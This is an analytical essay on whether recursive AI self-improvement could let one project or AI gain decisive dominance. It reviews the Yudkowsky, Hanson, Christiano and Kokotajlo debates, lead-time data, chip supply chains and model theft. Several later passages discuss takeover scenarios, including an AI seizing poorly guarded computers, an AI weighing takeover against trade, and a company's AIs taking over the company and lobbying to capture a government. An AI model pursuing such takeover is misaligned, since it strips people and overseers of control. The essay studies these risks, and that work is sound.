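Evidence on overall progress is even scarcer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. This is evidence against a very strong feedback loop, but a laboratory that had become 1.8 times as fast would also fall short of a doubling. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. However, OpenAI's own post shows success rates on researchers' tasks generally rising from January to July, so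 whether the results improved seems to depend on which tasks one counts.

### The missing experiment

A laboratory could run Yudkowsky's test directly by randomly assigning research teams either its newest model or last year's, while keeping each team's computing power the same. After a few months, it would compare how much each team had reduced the computing needed to train a model to a given standard. One trial would measure the effect of better AI on research. The argument about recursion depends on whether that effect is growing, which the laboratory could find out by repeating the trial with every new model.

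The trial would have some of the problems that Tyler raised about Intel. Teams with the old model would still use code and findings from colleagues with the new one, so the comparison would understate the benefit. People also work around restrictions. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of processors allocated to training and experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

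Cunningham and his coauthors call for randomised trials to measure how much productivity rises with extra AI capability, and suggest cheaper measures. A company could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would help show whether experiments are the bottleneck. Companies could also publish how fast their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances AI produces. Cunningham and his coauthors found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research, and little on the computing used to train models since 2024.

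No independent series of such measurements exists, because the companies control the unreleased models, the research teams and the records, and have commercial reasons to keep much of this private. Anthropic intends to publish its measures regularly, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company also plans to bring in outside evaluators, with access comparable to that of its own employees. Those evaluators could check the ratings behind the 26%. But the index records who does the work, so even a long, well-audited series would not show how much progress would slow if Anthropic's researchers had to go back to last year's Claude.

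## Whether the feedback loop can close inside one project

The argument that recursive self-improvement would let one AI system dominate all others needs five premises:

1. Improvements feed back, so a better AI is also better at improving AI.
2. The returns are high enough for progress to accelerate.
3. The loop closes inside one project, which can keep improving without much help from the rest of the world.
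4. The gains stay in that project long enough to matter.
5. Greater capability turns into control over others.

The first premise is true to some degree in AI laboratories today, and estimates of r, the returns to research, do not settle whether the second is true. But both could be true of the AI industry as a whole without any company pulling ahead. The third premise is that the acceleration occurs within a single project. The fourth and fifth, on how long a lead lasts and what its owner can do with it, matter only if the third is true.

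A project may fail to close the loop because it lacks ideas or materials. As Yudkowsky argued about Engelbart's team, a project that gets almost all its ideas from outside gains little by making its own researchers more productive. If it produces half its ideas itself, making its researchers ten times as productive makes its progress 5.5 times as fast. A project can in principle replace outside ideas with better ones of its own, but if it needs chips that only another company can make, it has to buy them. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued mostly about ideas.

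### Why improvements might not travel

Yudkowsky made his case in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", a post of 3 December 2008 that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted. He began by describing the future he thought Hanson expected, though he warned that he might have it wrong. In that future, many specialised AIs are each very good in their own field, but none is as broadly competent as a person. They trade knowledge and skills, and the economy of AIs, people and companies improves itself exponentially, which no single AI could do alone.

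Yudkowsky objected first to the specialisation. A human ability comes from many specialised parts of the brain passing information to each other. Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion by inhuman methods, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a machine to do biological research without a whole mind behind it. Such a machine would be like an economy that could make only toasters. A machine that could form new hypotheses and plan in the real world could also learn many other jobs.

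He also thought that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. In 2008 a programmer could get a database of chess games, but nobody sold knowledge that one AI had already processed and another could use directly. If two AIs with identical code each see an apple for the first time, each forms its own internal concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so they in effect think in different languages. The problem is much worse if their designs also differ.

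Yudkowsky thought the same barrier would apply to improvements in an AI's code. An AI can change its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI built differently. So the improvements, and the further improvements they led to, would probably stay where they were made.

Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions. Designers might build a family of AIs to share what they learned, and a few general algorithms might be worth selling to everyone. But an AI that could understand a new algorithm and install it in itself would already be able to do AI theory, and he expected takeoff to have begun by then. A market in improvements would therefore require many AIs to become capable of AI theory before any of them took off.

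If that did happen, he still expected AIs as a group to leave humans behind, but that doesn't require the third premise.

### Hanson on self-sufficiency and content

Hanson had criticised this kind of scenario nine years earlier in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), which grouped a local takeoff with space colonies and nanotechnology that can make anything. In each case, people imagined some part of the world depending unusually little on the rest, which economists call autarky. Hanson thought the worldwide division of labour had made people rich and they would not give it up any time soon. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead.

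He thought a local takeoff required a field whose progress depended only on advances within that field. A small team would have to be able to keep making those advances, and the advances would have to be enough for the team to take over the world.

When Hanson posted extracts from the essay during the 2008 debate, a commenter replied that isolated groups were not the main concern, and that a company like Google uses what everyone else produces without sharing everything it builds. This is a good reply, because a project that buys chips and reads published research while keeping its own results secret is not self-sufficient, but can still improve faster than its rivals if those results matter enough.

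On 6 December, Hanson answered Yudkowsky's point about incompatible designs in "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that new technologies usually start out in many styles and then converge, and that people who stick with odd standards end up on the margins. He thought the variety at AI conferences showed only that researchers were more interested in writing papers than in building real systems. Commercial developers, he argued, try much harder to match standards.

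The deeper disagreement was about what an intelligent system consists of. Hanson held that any complex system, such as a cell or an economy, needs a great deal of good content as well as good structure. He counted as content anything in a mind that helps it pay attention to the right patterns, as well as facts like the name of France's capital. He wrote that creating human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy".

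Yudkowsky suggested a human baby as a possible example of raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson answered that babies also inherit a lot of information about which patterns to expect, and that parents direct their babies' attention and tell them things. He thought an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

If Hanson was right that a project needs far more content than a small team can write, the project has to draw on other people's. But if most of a system's ability comes from architecture, a small team could find the right design on its own and keep it to itself.

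In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson objected that intelligence is just the name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which uses many specialised modules. A system that innovates well in every area would need thousands of good modules, more than he thought a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could build. In his own years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He compared a superintelligence built by one project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who forges "industry" by himself.

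Hanson (2017) argued in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that for a local explosion to occur, a team that is tiny by world standards would have to find one big innovation in its AI's architecture, or cross some natural threshold, that quickly leads to several more innovations. Within hours to months, its AI would have to become better at either innovating or stealing resources than the rest of the world put together, including all the other AI teams trying to do the same things.

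How demanding this is depends on the project's initial size. These figures are for a project trying to match everyone else combined, assuming research output is proportional to effort.

| Project's share of the world's research effort | How many times as productive as everyone else it must be |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 3 |

Hanson's incredulity is reasonable for the top two rows, but the leading AI companies are no longer tiny. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that argues against a fast takeoff, still describes two or maybe three laboratories as an emerging oligopoly with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. A company with a quarter of the world's AI research effort would need to become three times as productive as its rivals, which is far easier to believe than a thousand times as productive. A company that large can also write or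 buy much of the content Hanson thought a small team would lack.

### Christiano's argument from weaker versions

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about the later debate, describes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) observed that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. He argued that if many people are trying to build an AI that improves itself rapidly, someone will first build one that improves itself a little more slowly. That weaker AI would already be very useful, so it would change the world before the stronger one existed.

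Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with a faster takeoff. He defined it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year.

He named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the pattern, and thought the best counterargument was the gap between chimpanzees and humans. But evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas companies will try to make every version of their AI as useful as they can. So he didn't expect an AI just short of human ability to be as economically useless as a chimpanzee.

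In an online discussion of the essay in September (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Christiano asked when AI would take over from people as the main source of AI progress. He thought this would happen when AI was contributing about as fast as people were. It made no sense to him that people would still be ahead until the day AI could double its capability in ten seconds. He expected that at some point people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as people alone. The next doubling in speed might take six months, and the one after that three. Progress would accelerate sharply, but the whole field would be involved from the beginning.

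Yudkowsky granted that weaker AIs would come first but denied that they would matter much. He said he knew of no earlier company that had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its market value. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of our effect on the environment. He expected regulation and bureaucracy to block most of what weaker AIs could do economically. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval still takes months.

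Christiano argued that a system mediocre at self-improvement would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky again used the analogy of a nuclear pile, saying there was a "very huge gap in output behavior" between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He added that the mediocre system might come only shortly before the great one. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to barely being able to build AI, which is an instant by evolutionary standards. By analogy, the gap between the two AI systems might be only a month or an hour.

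The two factors lead to very different results, but only after many rounds. If one neutron starts the chain, these are the total numbers of neutrons.

| Rounds | Factor of 0.999 | Factor of 1.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21.9 million |

After 100 rounds, an observer could hardly tell the two apart. In a pile of plutonium, 10,000 rounds take less than a second, but in AI improvement they would take 192 years if each round took a week. So crossing the threshold produces a sudden jump only if the rounds are very short or the factor keeps rising well past 1. Yudkowsky expected both, but the comparison with plutonium is not by itself a reason to expect them.

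He also attacked Christiano's measure of progress. He asked whether speeding up every part of research except the journal editors would stop the field from ever moving twice as fast, and so rule out foom. Christiano answered that he meant the field's actual output, bottlenecks included, and that he would be wrong if a human bottleneck prevented the doubling. Christiano also conceded that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing.

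Later events mostly fit Christiano's account. He had predicted bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, which would speed up programming a great deal before anything more dramatic happened. Several companies now sell such assistants and use them in their own research, and Anthropic's assistants write most of its code. Yudkowsky could reply that nothing more dramatic has happened yet, so nobody knows how much warning the assistants gave.

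Christiano's argument implies that an obscure project is unlikely to overtake the world without warning, because many others will have nearly as good a loop when its loop starts. But a gradual takeoff can still have one winner, as in the model with two competitors when gains are private and p is above 1, so his argument does not refute the third premise.

### How the leading systems were built

In his December 2008 post, Yudkowsky also listed the paths to advanced AI he considered possible. In one, programmers with only partial insight make a mind that performs many tasks well but can't do AI theory. They then use huge amounts of hardware to bring it fairly smoothly to average human ability. He thought this path unlikely and wrote that it would count against him to some degree if it happened. It describes language models up to about 2024 well.

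Yudkowsky did better on generality. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used one algorithm to learn chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word, and it could then translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic. Companies now sell the same models to programmers, lawyers and biologists. This favours Yudkowsky's picture of AI as one whole mind over Hanson's picture of thousands of separately built modules. In 2014 Hanson thought that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, and progress since then has been much faster.

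Architecture also mattered more than Hanson expected. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023 to one change, from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. But Google researchers, who invented the transformer, published it in 2017. Its advantage over the LSTM also grows with computing power, so a small team would have gained much less from it.

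The evidence on content favours Hanson. Language models inherit human knowledge in big chunks by learning from trillions of words that millions of people wrote. Yudkowsky fairly cites DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a case of one laboratory combining pieces that nobody else knew how to combine. But AlphaFold 2 also learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists around the world had worked out by experiment over half a century. However, nobody had to give either kind of system its knowledge piece by piece, as Lenat tried to do with Cyc.

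Dependence on human data may also be declining. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that practised on problems whose answers a program could check. Its score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71% without any human examples of how to reason. R1-Zero still depended on human data, because it started from a model that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. But a company can buy or collect that data once, and then generate much of the later training data itself. This supports Yudkowsky's view, at least in fields like mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

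Yudkowsky was half right about trade between AIs. Two networks trained separately, even with the same design, store what they learn in different forms, so nobody can simply move a piece of one into the other. Researchers can often average two networks that started as copies of the same trained model, which resembles the exception he made for AIs in one family. But he did not foresee that AIs would share human language. DeepSeek used its R1 model to prepare 800,000 examples, mostly of worked reasoning, and trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them, which made those models much better at reasoning. Hanson's prediction that designs would converge has come true, since most leading models are variants of the transformer.

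This weakens the locality argument considerably. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay within one project because other AIs could not use them, but today other AIs usually could. If improvements stay within one project now, it is because companies keep them secret, which depends on people as much as on the technology.

Capital spending is the clearest point in favour of Hanson and Christiano. In the 2021 discussion Christiano forecast that, before any takeoff, investors would put perhaps trillions of dollars into AI research, chip development and new computing clusters. An AI company would then be competing with a whole industry, rather than making a leap in a neglected field as DeepMind had with board games. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Mint reported in February 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had together made more than $400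 billion of capital investments in 2025. Spending has therefore moved a long way towards Christiano's forecast, although not all of that money was for AI, much of the AI spending serves customers instead of research, and he had also imagined revenues in the trillions.

A few clever people working alone cannot run a project this expensive. Such a project has to persuade investors, sell products and buy equipment, all of which tie it to the rest of the economy. The expense also keeps most competitors out, so it makes dominance by a tiny project much less likely and dominance by a large one somewhat more likely.

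### Software, chip design and chip production

Even if a company relied on outsiders to get its resources, it may not need them during a takeoff. If it already owns its data centres and has collected its training data, it might improve its software for months with little more than electricity and spare parts. Whether that is enough depends on which feedback loop drives the takeoff. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025): AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and help build more chips.

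The software loop could fit inside one company, because the AI could propose a better training method, test it on chips the company already has, and train its successor on the same chips. Davidson and his coauthors therefore expect an explosion through software alone to concentrate power more than the other kinds would, most likely in whichever company or country is already ahead. But the loop works only if r is above 1 on fixed hardware and experiments don't need ever more computing power.

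Even then, as Hanson pointed out in 2014, a project that keeps its innovations to itself gives up revenue it could have used to grow. Suppose a company stops buying chips for six months while its rivals' computing power grows at a rate of threefold a year. The rivals end up with about 1.7 times as much as before, so the company falls behind unless its software improves at least 1.7 times as much as theirs. If it expects its software to become ten times better in those six months, isolation could still be worthwhile.

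The loop through chip design is harder to keep inside one project. Google comes closest, because it designs its own AI chips and has already used AlphaEvolve to simplify one of their circuits. But it relies mainly on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them, as does Nvidia, which designs most of the AI chips that other companies use. A better design helps the AI that produced it only after the new chips are made and installed, so each round takes at least many months.

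Building more chips involves many more companies. Most of the specialised memory in AI chips comes from South Korea. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine has about 100,000 parts, including mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. To speed up this loop, AI would have to improve work in all these places, including a lot of physical work that needs robots or people. Hanson's account of the division of labour describes this loop very well.

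The second and third premises can therefore conflict. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research makes software 2^0.7 times as efficient, so r for software is 0.7. The software loop then fades if it runs alone. If the same doubling also makes chips 2^0.5 times as good, the returns add up to 1.2, because the number of AI researchers depends on software and hardware together. Progress then accelerates, but only if chip manufacturers cooperate, and they normally sell to the company's rivals too.

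A rich enough company could try to control more of the chain by buying suppliers or building its own factories. But a leading chip factory takes years to build and would still need machines from ASML. Governments have more power over these firms than any company does. The United States has used that power since 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. But no country contains the whole chain, so if acceleration depends on making more and better chips, closing the loop would take a group of allied countries.

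## Whether a lead lasts long enough to become dominance

Even a project that can improve its AI without outside help has to get far enough ahead to control its rivals, and it has to act before they catch up. The same lead in time gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If capability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable.

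| Lead | Capability doubles every year | Every month | Every week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 1.01 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Seven weeks | 1.1 | 3 | 128 |
| Three months | 1.2 | 8 | about 8,000 |

Three months contain thirteen weekly doublings, so a company with a three-month lead has 2^13, or about 8,000, times as much of whatever is doubling. If that is the number of AI researchers it can run on its chips, it has about 8,000 times as many researchers as its rival, but this doesn't make each one 8,000 times as clever.

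Reading along a row assumes that L, the follower's delay, stays the same while progress speeds up. L stays the same in the model with two competitors if both have equally good self-improvement loops and keep all their gains to themselves. If the gains spread to the follower, L can shrink along with the doubling time, and the leader may end up no further ahead than before.

### Comparing the lead with the takeoff

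In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the lead with the length of the takeoff to work out when a project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Like Hanson, he thought a takeoff lasting days would favour a single project and one lasting decades would not. A takeoff lasting months or years could go either way.

In one of Bostrom's examples, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the "crossover", the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom expected especially explosive growth just after the crossover, so he thought a leader might gain a decisive advantage even in a takeoff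 that was not fast. The example works only if the rival learns little from the leader during those twelve months.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a short lead could be enough for dominance even if many projects advanced together. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Military technology had gone out of date quickly in the past, he pointed out, as when iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years. He thought that at several points in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should therefore be enough. He put the chance that one project or AI would get a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

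He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, writing, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose an industry produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 that it has kept secret, so it is three years ahead. If everyone then innovates ten times as fast, a rival can produce 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

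In terms of the table, suppose the doubling time falls from a year to a month and a three-month lead shrinks in proportion, to about a week. The leader is 1.2 times as capable as the follower in both cases. So a faster takeoff makes a lead more valuable only if the leader also produces and keeps a large share of its own progress.

Kokotajlo still thought that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, but he offered no calculation for that threshold. A commenter added that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

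### How advances reach rivals

Hanson's list of forces that narrow the gap between competitors includes leaks, shared standards, trade and cross-ownership. All four operate among AI companies, though they pass on different things.

Developers can learn methods that others publish. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as the full o1 model on many tests, and published its method and the model. By selling o1, OpenAI had already shown its rivals that the approach worked.

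Employees who leave take with them knowledge that companies never publish, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California law voids most contracts that would stop people from joining a competitor. Less knowledge could spread this way if AI does most of the research, because fewer people would need to know the secrets.

A company can also train its model on a rival's outputs, which researchers call distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation helps a follower catch up with a model it can query, but it is a poor way to overtake that model and can't be used on one the leader never releases.

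Theft could give a rival everything at once. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. A stolen design still has to be built. As Kokotajlo noted, the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. A trained AI model, however, is a set of files, and a thief with enough of the right chips could run it immediately. Most companies use similar chips and model designs, which makes a stolen model easier to use.

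Trade and cross-ownership mainly pass on money. In November 2025 Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Hanson was right that such deals make losing easier to bear. But a shareholder gets part of the profits, not a copy of the model, and only while courts can make the company pay. Cross-ownership therefore does little to stop one project from getting ahead, and it would protect the other investors least if that project became too powerful to sue.

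### Keeping the best model inside

If better models greatly speed up research, a company's newest model may be worth more as a researcher than as a product. Keeping the model internal prevents competitors from distilling it and hides what is possible, although employees can still leave and spies can still steal secrets. Holding a model back is also practical. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before releasing the model publicly. The purpose was security, but a company could use the same arrangement to protect a lead.

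Hanson objected that a secretive project gives up revenue, but this is much less of a problem if the project can sell an older model. Suppose a company is three months ahead and sells only what it had three months ago. Its product is about as good as its closest rival's best, so it can still find customers. The model it keeps for itself is 1.2 times as capable as the one it sells if capability doubles every year, which hardly justifies secrecy, but eight times as capable if capability doubles every month. The incentive for secrecy thus grows with the strength of the self-improvement loop, so companies' openness today is weak evidence of how open they would be with a stronger loop. Serving customers would still use chips that could be used for research, so the company would have to decide how much research to give up for revenue.

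### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI has tracked which released model has the highest score on its capabilities index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, including Claude 3 Opus, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times". That figure counts changes between models. Fewer were changes between companies, because a company often overtakes itself. For example, o1 replaced OpenAI's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI's scores imply that OpenAI later had another long run, which began when GPT-5.2 Pro took the lead on 11 December 2025 and was still going in mid-June, more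 than six months later. Claude Opus 4.6 passed GPT-5.2 Pro on 5 February, but OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day with a slightly higher score, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

OpenAI's lead did not grow during those months. GPT-5.2 Pro started 1.3 points ahead of Google's best model. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro was only 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, about a week's progress at the rate the top score had been rising. Differences this small are well within the index's margin of error, so OpenAI may not have been ahead.

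Models that anyone can download have stayed fairly close too. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, from January to May 2026, compared with three months and 7 points in an earlier estimate. The lag varies by test, and was about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

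Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI, which is good evidence against strong cumulative advantage so far. In 2023, OpenAI had almost a year's lead, the best-known product and far more money than Anthropic. In the urn model, an exponent g well above 1 would have made that lead increasingly hard to lose. OpenAI has won many rounds since, but it hasn't pulled away. The lead time would also have stayed constant if each company's gains had remained private and their self-improvement loops had been equally good. Instead it fell from most of a year to perhaps a week, so either the followers were improving faster or the leader's gains were reaching them.

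The same record is weak evidence about what would happen with a stronger loop, because AI did only a small part of AI research for most of these years. If a company's newer model made its researchers 10% faster than their rivals, they would gain about five days' work during a seven-week lead, which a delayed release could easily hide. If the model made them three times as fast, they would gain fourteen weeks' work in the same period. Short leads are therefore to be expected while feedback is weak, whether or not strong feedback produces dominance.

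The index also covers only released models, so it would not show whether a company had a much better model that it used only internally.

### Revenue, chips, people and data

A company can also build on earlier success without recursive self-improvement. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, uses its title term for an early lead that becomes lasting because AI capability, its use in the economy and reinvestment reinforce each other. The report argues that rivals can reach similar capabilities without similar economic results. If this is right, the short leads on Epoch AI's index could hide a growing financial gap between companies.

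However, OpenAI's early lead in customers and revenue has not been decisive. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $1 billion a year, far less than OpenAI's. By August 2026, Anthropic's was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Most of that growth came long after OpenAI had established itself with the public.

Whether revenue can produce a runaway lead depends on how strongly customers favour the better model. Suppose that two companies spend everything they earn on chips, that four times as many chips make a model twice as capable, and that revenue is proportional to capability raised to a power s. A model that is 10% more capable then earns 21% more if s is 2 and 46% more if s is 4. When s is 2, a company with four times as many chips earns four times as much, so the leader's share of the chips stays the same. That share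 grows only if s is above 2. Open models that do much of the same work cheaply tend to keep s low.

Chips are the most exclusive of these resources, since two companies cannot use the same chip at the same time. An advantage in chips also converts into lead time. If everyone's computing power triples each year, a company with twice as much as its rival has a lead of about seven and a half months, the time the rival needs to reach the company's current level.

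Using more computing power to train a model does not guarantee a better one. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI trained Grok 4 with about eight times as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. The Chinese company Moonshot used less than an eightieth as much as xAI to train Kimi K2.5, which came out about six and a half months after Grok 4 and also outscored it. Moonshot could build on half a year of other people's work, so its result is better evidence of how quickly methods spread than of whose researchers were better.

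The best researchers want to work at the leading laboratory, as Merton found among scientists, but they also leave it to join or found competitors, so talent only partly favours the leader. That could change if AI takes over research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, expects that if AI can do most work, the amount of AI a country or company can run will matter for economic power much as labour does today. The leader would then spend its revenue on chips to run AI researchers, which would not leave for a rival. Present advantages seem most likely to matter in this way, and the effect gets stronger as the feedback loop does.

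User data looks like a weaker advantage. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and the following month Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed all of OpenAI's models on Epoch AI's index. Having the most popular chatbot was not enough to keep OpenAI ahead on that index. Google also has plenty of user data, so the example does not show that such data is worthless.

### From capability to control

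A company or an AI with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it to establish a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. It had few bombs at first, and a war would have been terrible for its allies in Europe.

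Capability also takes time to turn into physical power. Suppose the leader's software doubles in capability every week but its factories double their output only once a year. A three-month lead then makes its software about 8,000 times as capable as a rival's, but its factories only about 1.2 times as productive. Better software would help the factories, but builders would still have to pour concrete and wait for machines to arrive. Kokotajlo's historical comparison leaves out this delay, because the country in it arrives in the past with its ships and aircraft already built.

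One of Yudkowsky's scenarios, in the posts that he and Hanson reprinted, avoids the problem of a lead being too short by assuming that advanced nanotechnology already exists. A country is one day ahead in running emulated human minds. Within two hours it has them thinking at a million times human speed, so they get about 2,500 years of thinking in the remaining 22 hours. Without machines that can rebuild hardware within hours, a one-day lead would give the country almost no advantage.

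A leader without such machines would have to rely on things that software can affect quickly, such as computer networks and people's opinions. AI already seems able to find weaknesses in software quickly. Epoch AI reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. An attacker with the same ability could have used such weaknesses to break into computers, and would be most dangerous if defenders lacked that ability. But these organisations disclosed the vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos to repair their own software.

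A leader could also seize resources before its rivals do, which Hanson called "Grab It First". Yudkowsky imagined an AI taking over badly protected computers, but most of the computing power that matters for AI now sits in large data centres. These would be harder to seize than a million home computers because their owners watch the machines closely and can switch them off.

A company may find it easier to extend its lead by buying up a scarce resource than by taking it through crime or violence. A company that is three months ahead could use its profits, or money from confident investors, to reserve most of the next two years' supply of chips. Its rivals might match its software three months later and still lack the chips to run it. The company's advantage could then last longer than three months, if suppliers agree to sell and governments allow it.

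### Total war or a property of the technology

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about control most directly at the end of November 2008. In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson objected to treating a new technology as a battle in which one side must win everything. He wrote that such a war exists whenever a substantial group believes it does, because everyone else then has to fight too. In his view, most conflicts take place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely hurt others much by spending what they gain. He argued that anyone who thinks AI is different needs an argument that does not depend on people expecting it to be different.

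Yudkowsky answered that "winner-take-all" describes a technology, not anyone's intentions. In a comment he distinguished three situations:

- If progress is smooth, nobody comes to dominate, even if competitors keep everything secret.
- If progress is steeper, a competitor that shares nothing pulls ahead through compounding, but sharing prevents this.
- If progress has cliffs, a single discovery can give its owner the option of taking over, even if everyone had shared everything up to that point.

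He thought progress would probably be steep in nanotechnology and have cliffs in AI. Hanson's warning about self-fulfilling expectations applies only to steep progress, where the decision to share changes the outcome. The urn model covers smooth and steep progress, depending on whether g is above 1, but not cliffs, because each win adds only one ball. The short leads of recent years are therefore evidence against steep progress but only weak evidence against cliffs, since nobody would see a cliff until someone reached it. This makes the claim about cliffs hard to refute, so Hanson was right to ask for a positive argument for it.

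Yudkowsky also argued that a hostile AI would use its advantage, because if sharing technology and trading were worth 10 to it and taking over the universe were worth 1,000, it would take over. This leaves out the chance of failure. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, an attempt is the better choice whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If trade were worth 900, the chance would have to be above 90%. With Yudkowsky's numbers, an AI might therefore attack long before it had a decisive advantage, and its failure might warn its rivals. Its gain from trade depends partly on whether others are strong enough to be worth trading with.

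In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky wrote that a singleton could be benevolent and that he found the alternative worse, because he expected powerful agents without any central authority to waste vast resources on attack and defence. He was also willing to reach a singleton by a slower route, such as a constitution under majority control. Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose the kind, but he worried about the war that creating one might require. He said that he might join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions. Much of their remaining disagreement was about the facts of AI progress.

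It also matters who has the lead. Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but Christiano did not think this plausible for a smaller body such as a company. A company's staff and data centres are in the territory of a country with police and an army. Kokotajlo answered that he imagined a company gaining control of the American government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism rather than fighting it, probably after the company's own AIs had taken over the company. Small groups have captured large states before, but they need allies inside the state, and it is unclear how much a lead in AI research helps to win them.

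### Brakes

Rivals and governments can also act together to prevent dominance. Kokotajlo thought coalitions to share AI research would be harder to organise than trade embargoes. He also pointed out that a successful coalition might itself gain a decisive advantage. Dominance by a coalition would still be better for most people than dominance by one company, if many countries had a say in the coalition.

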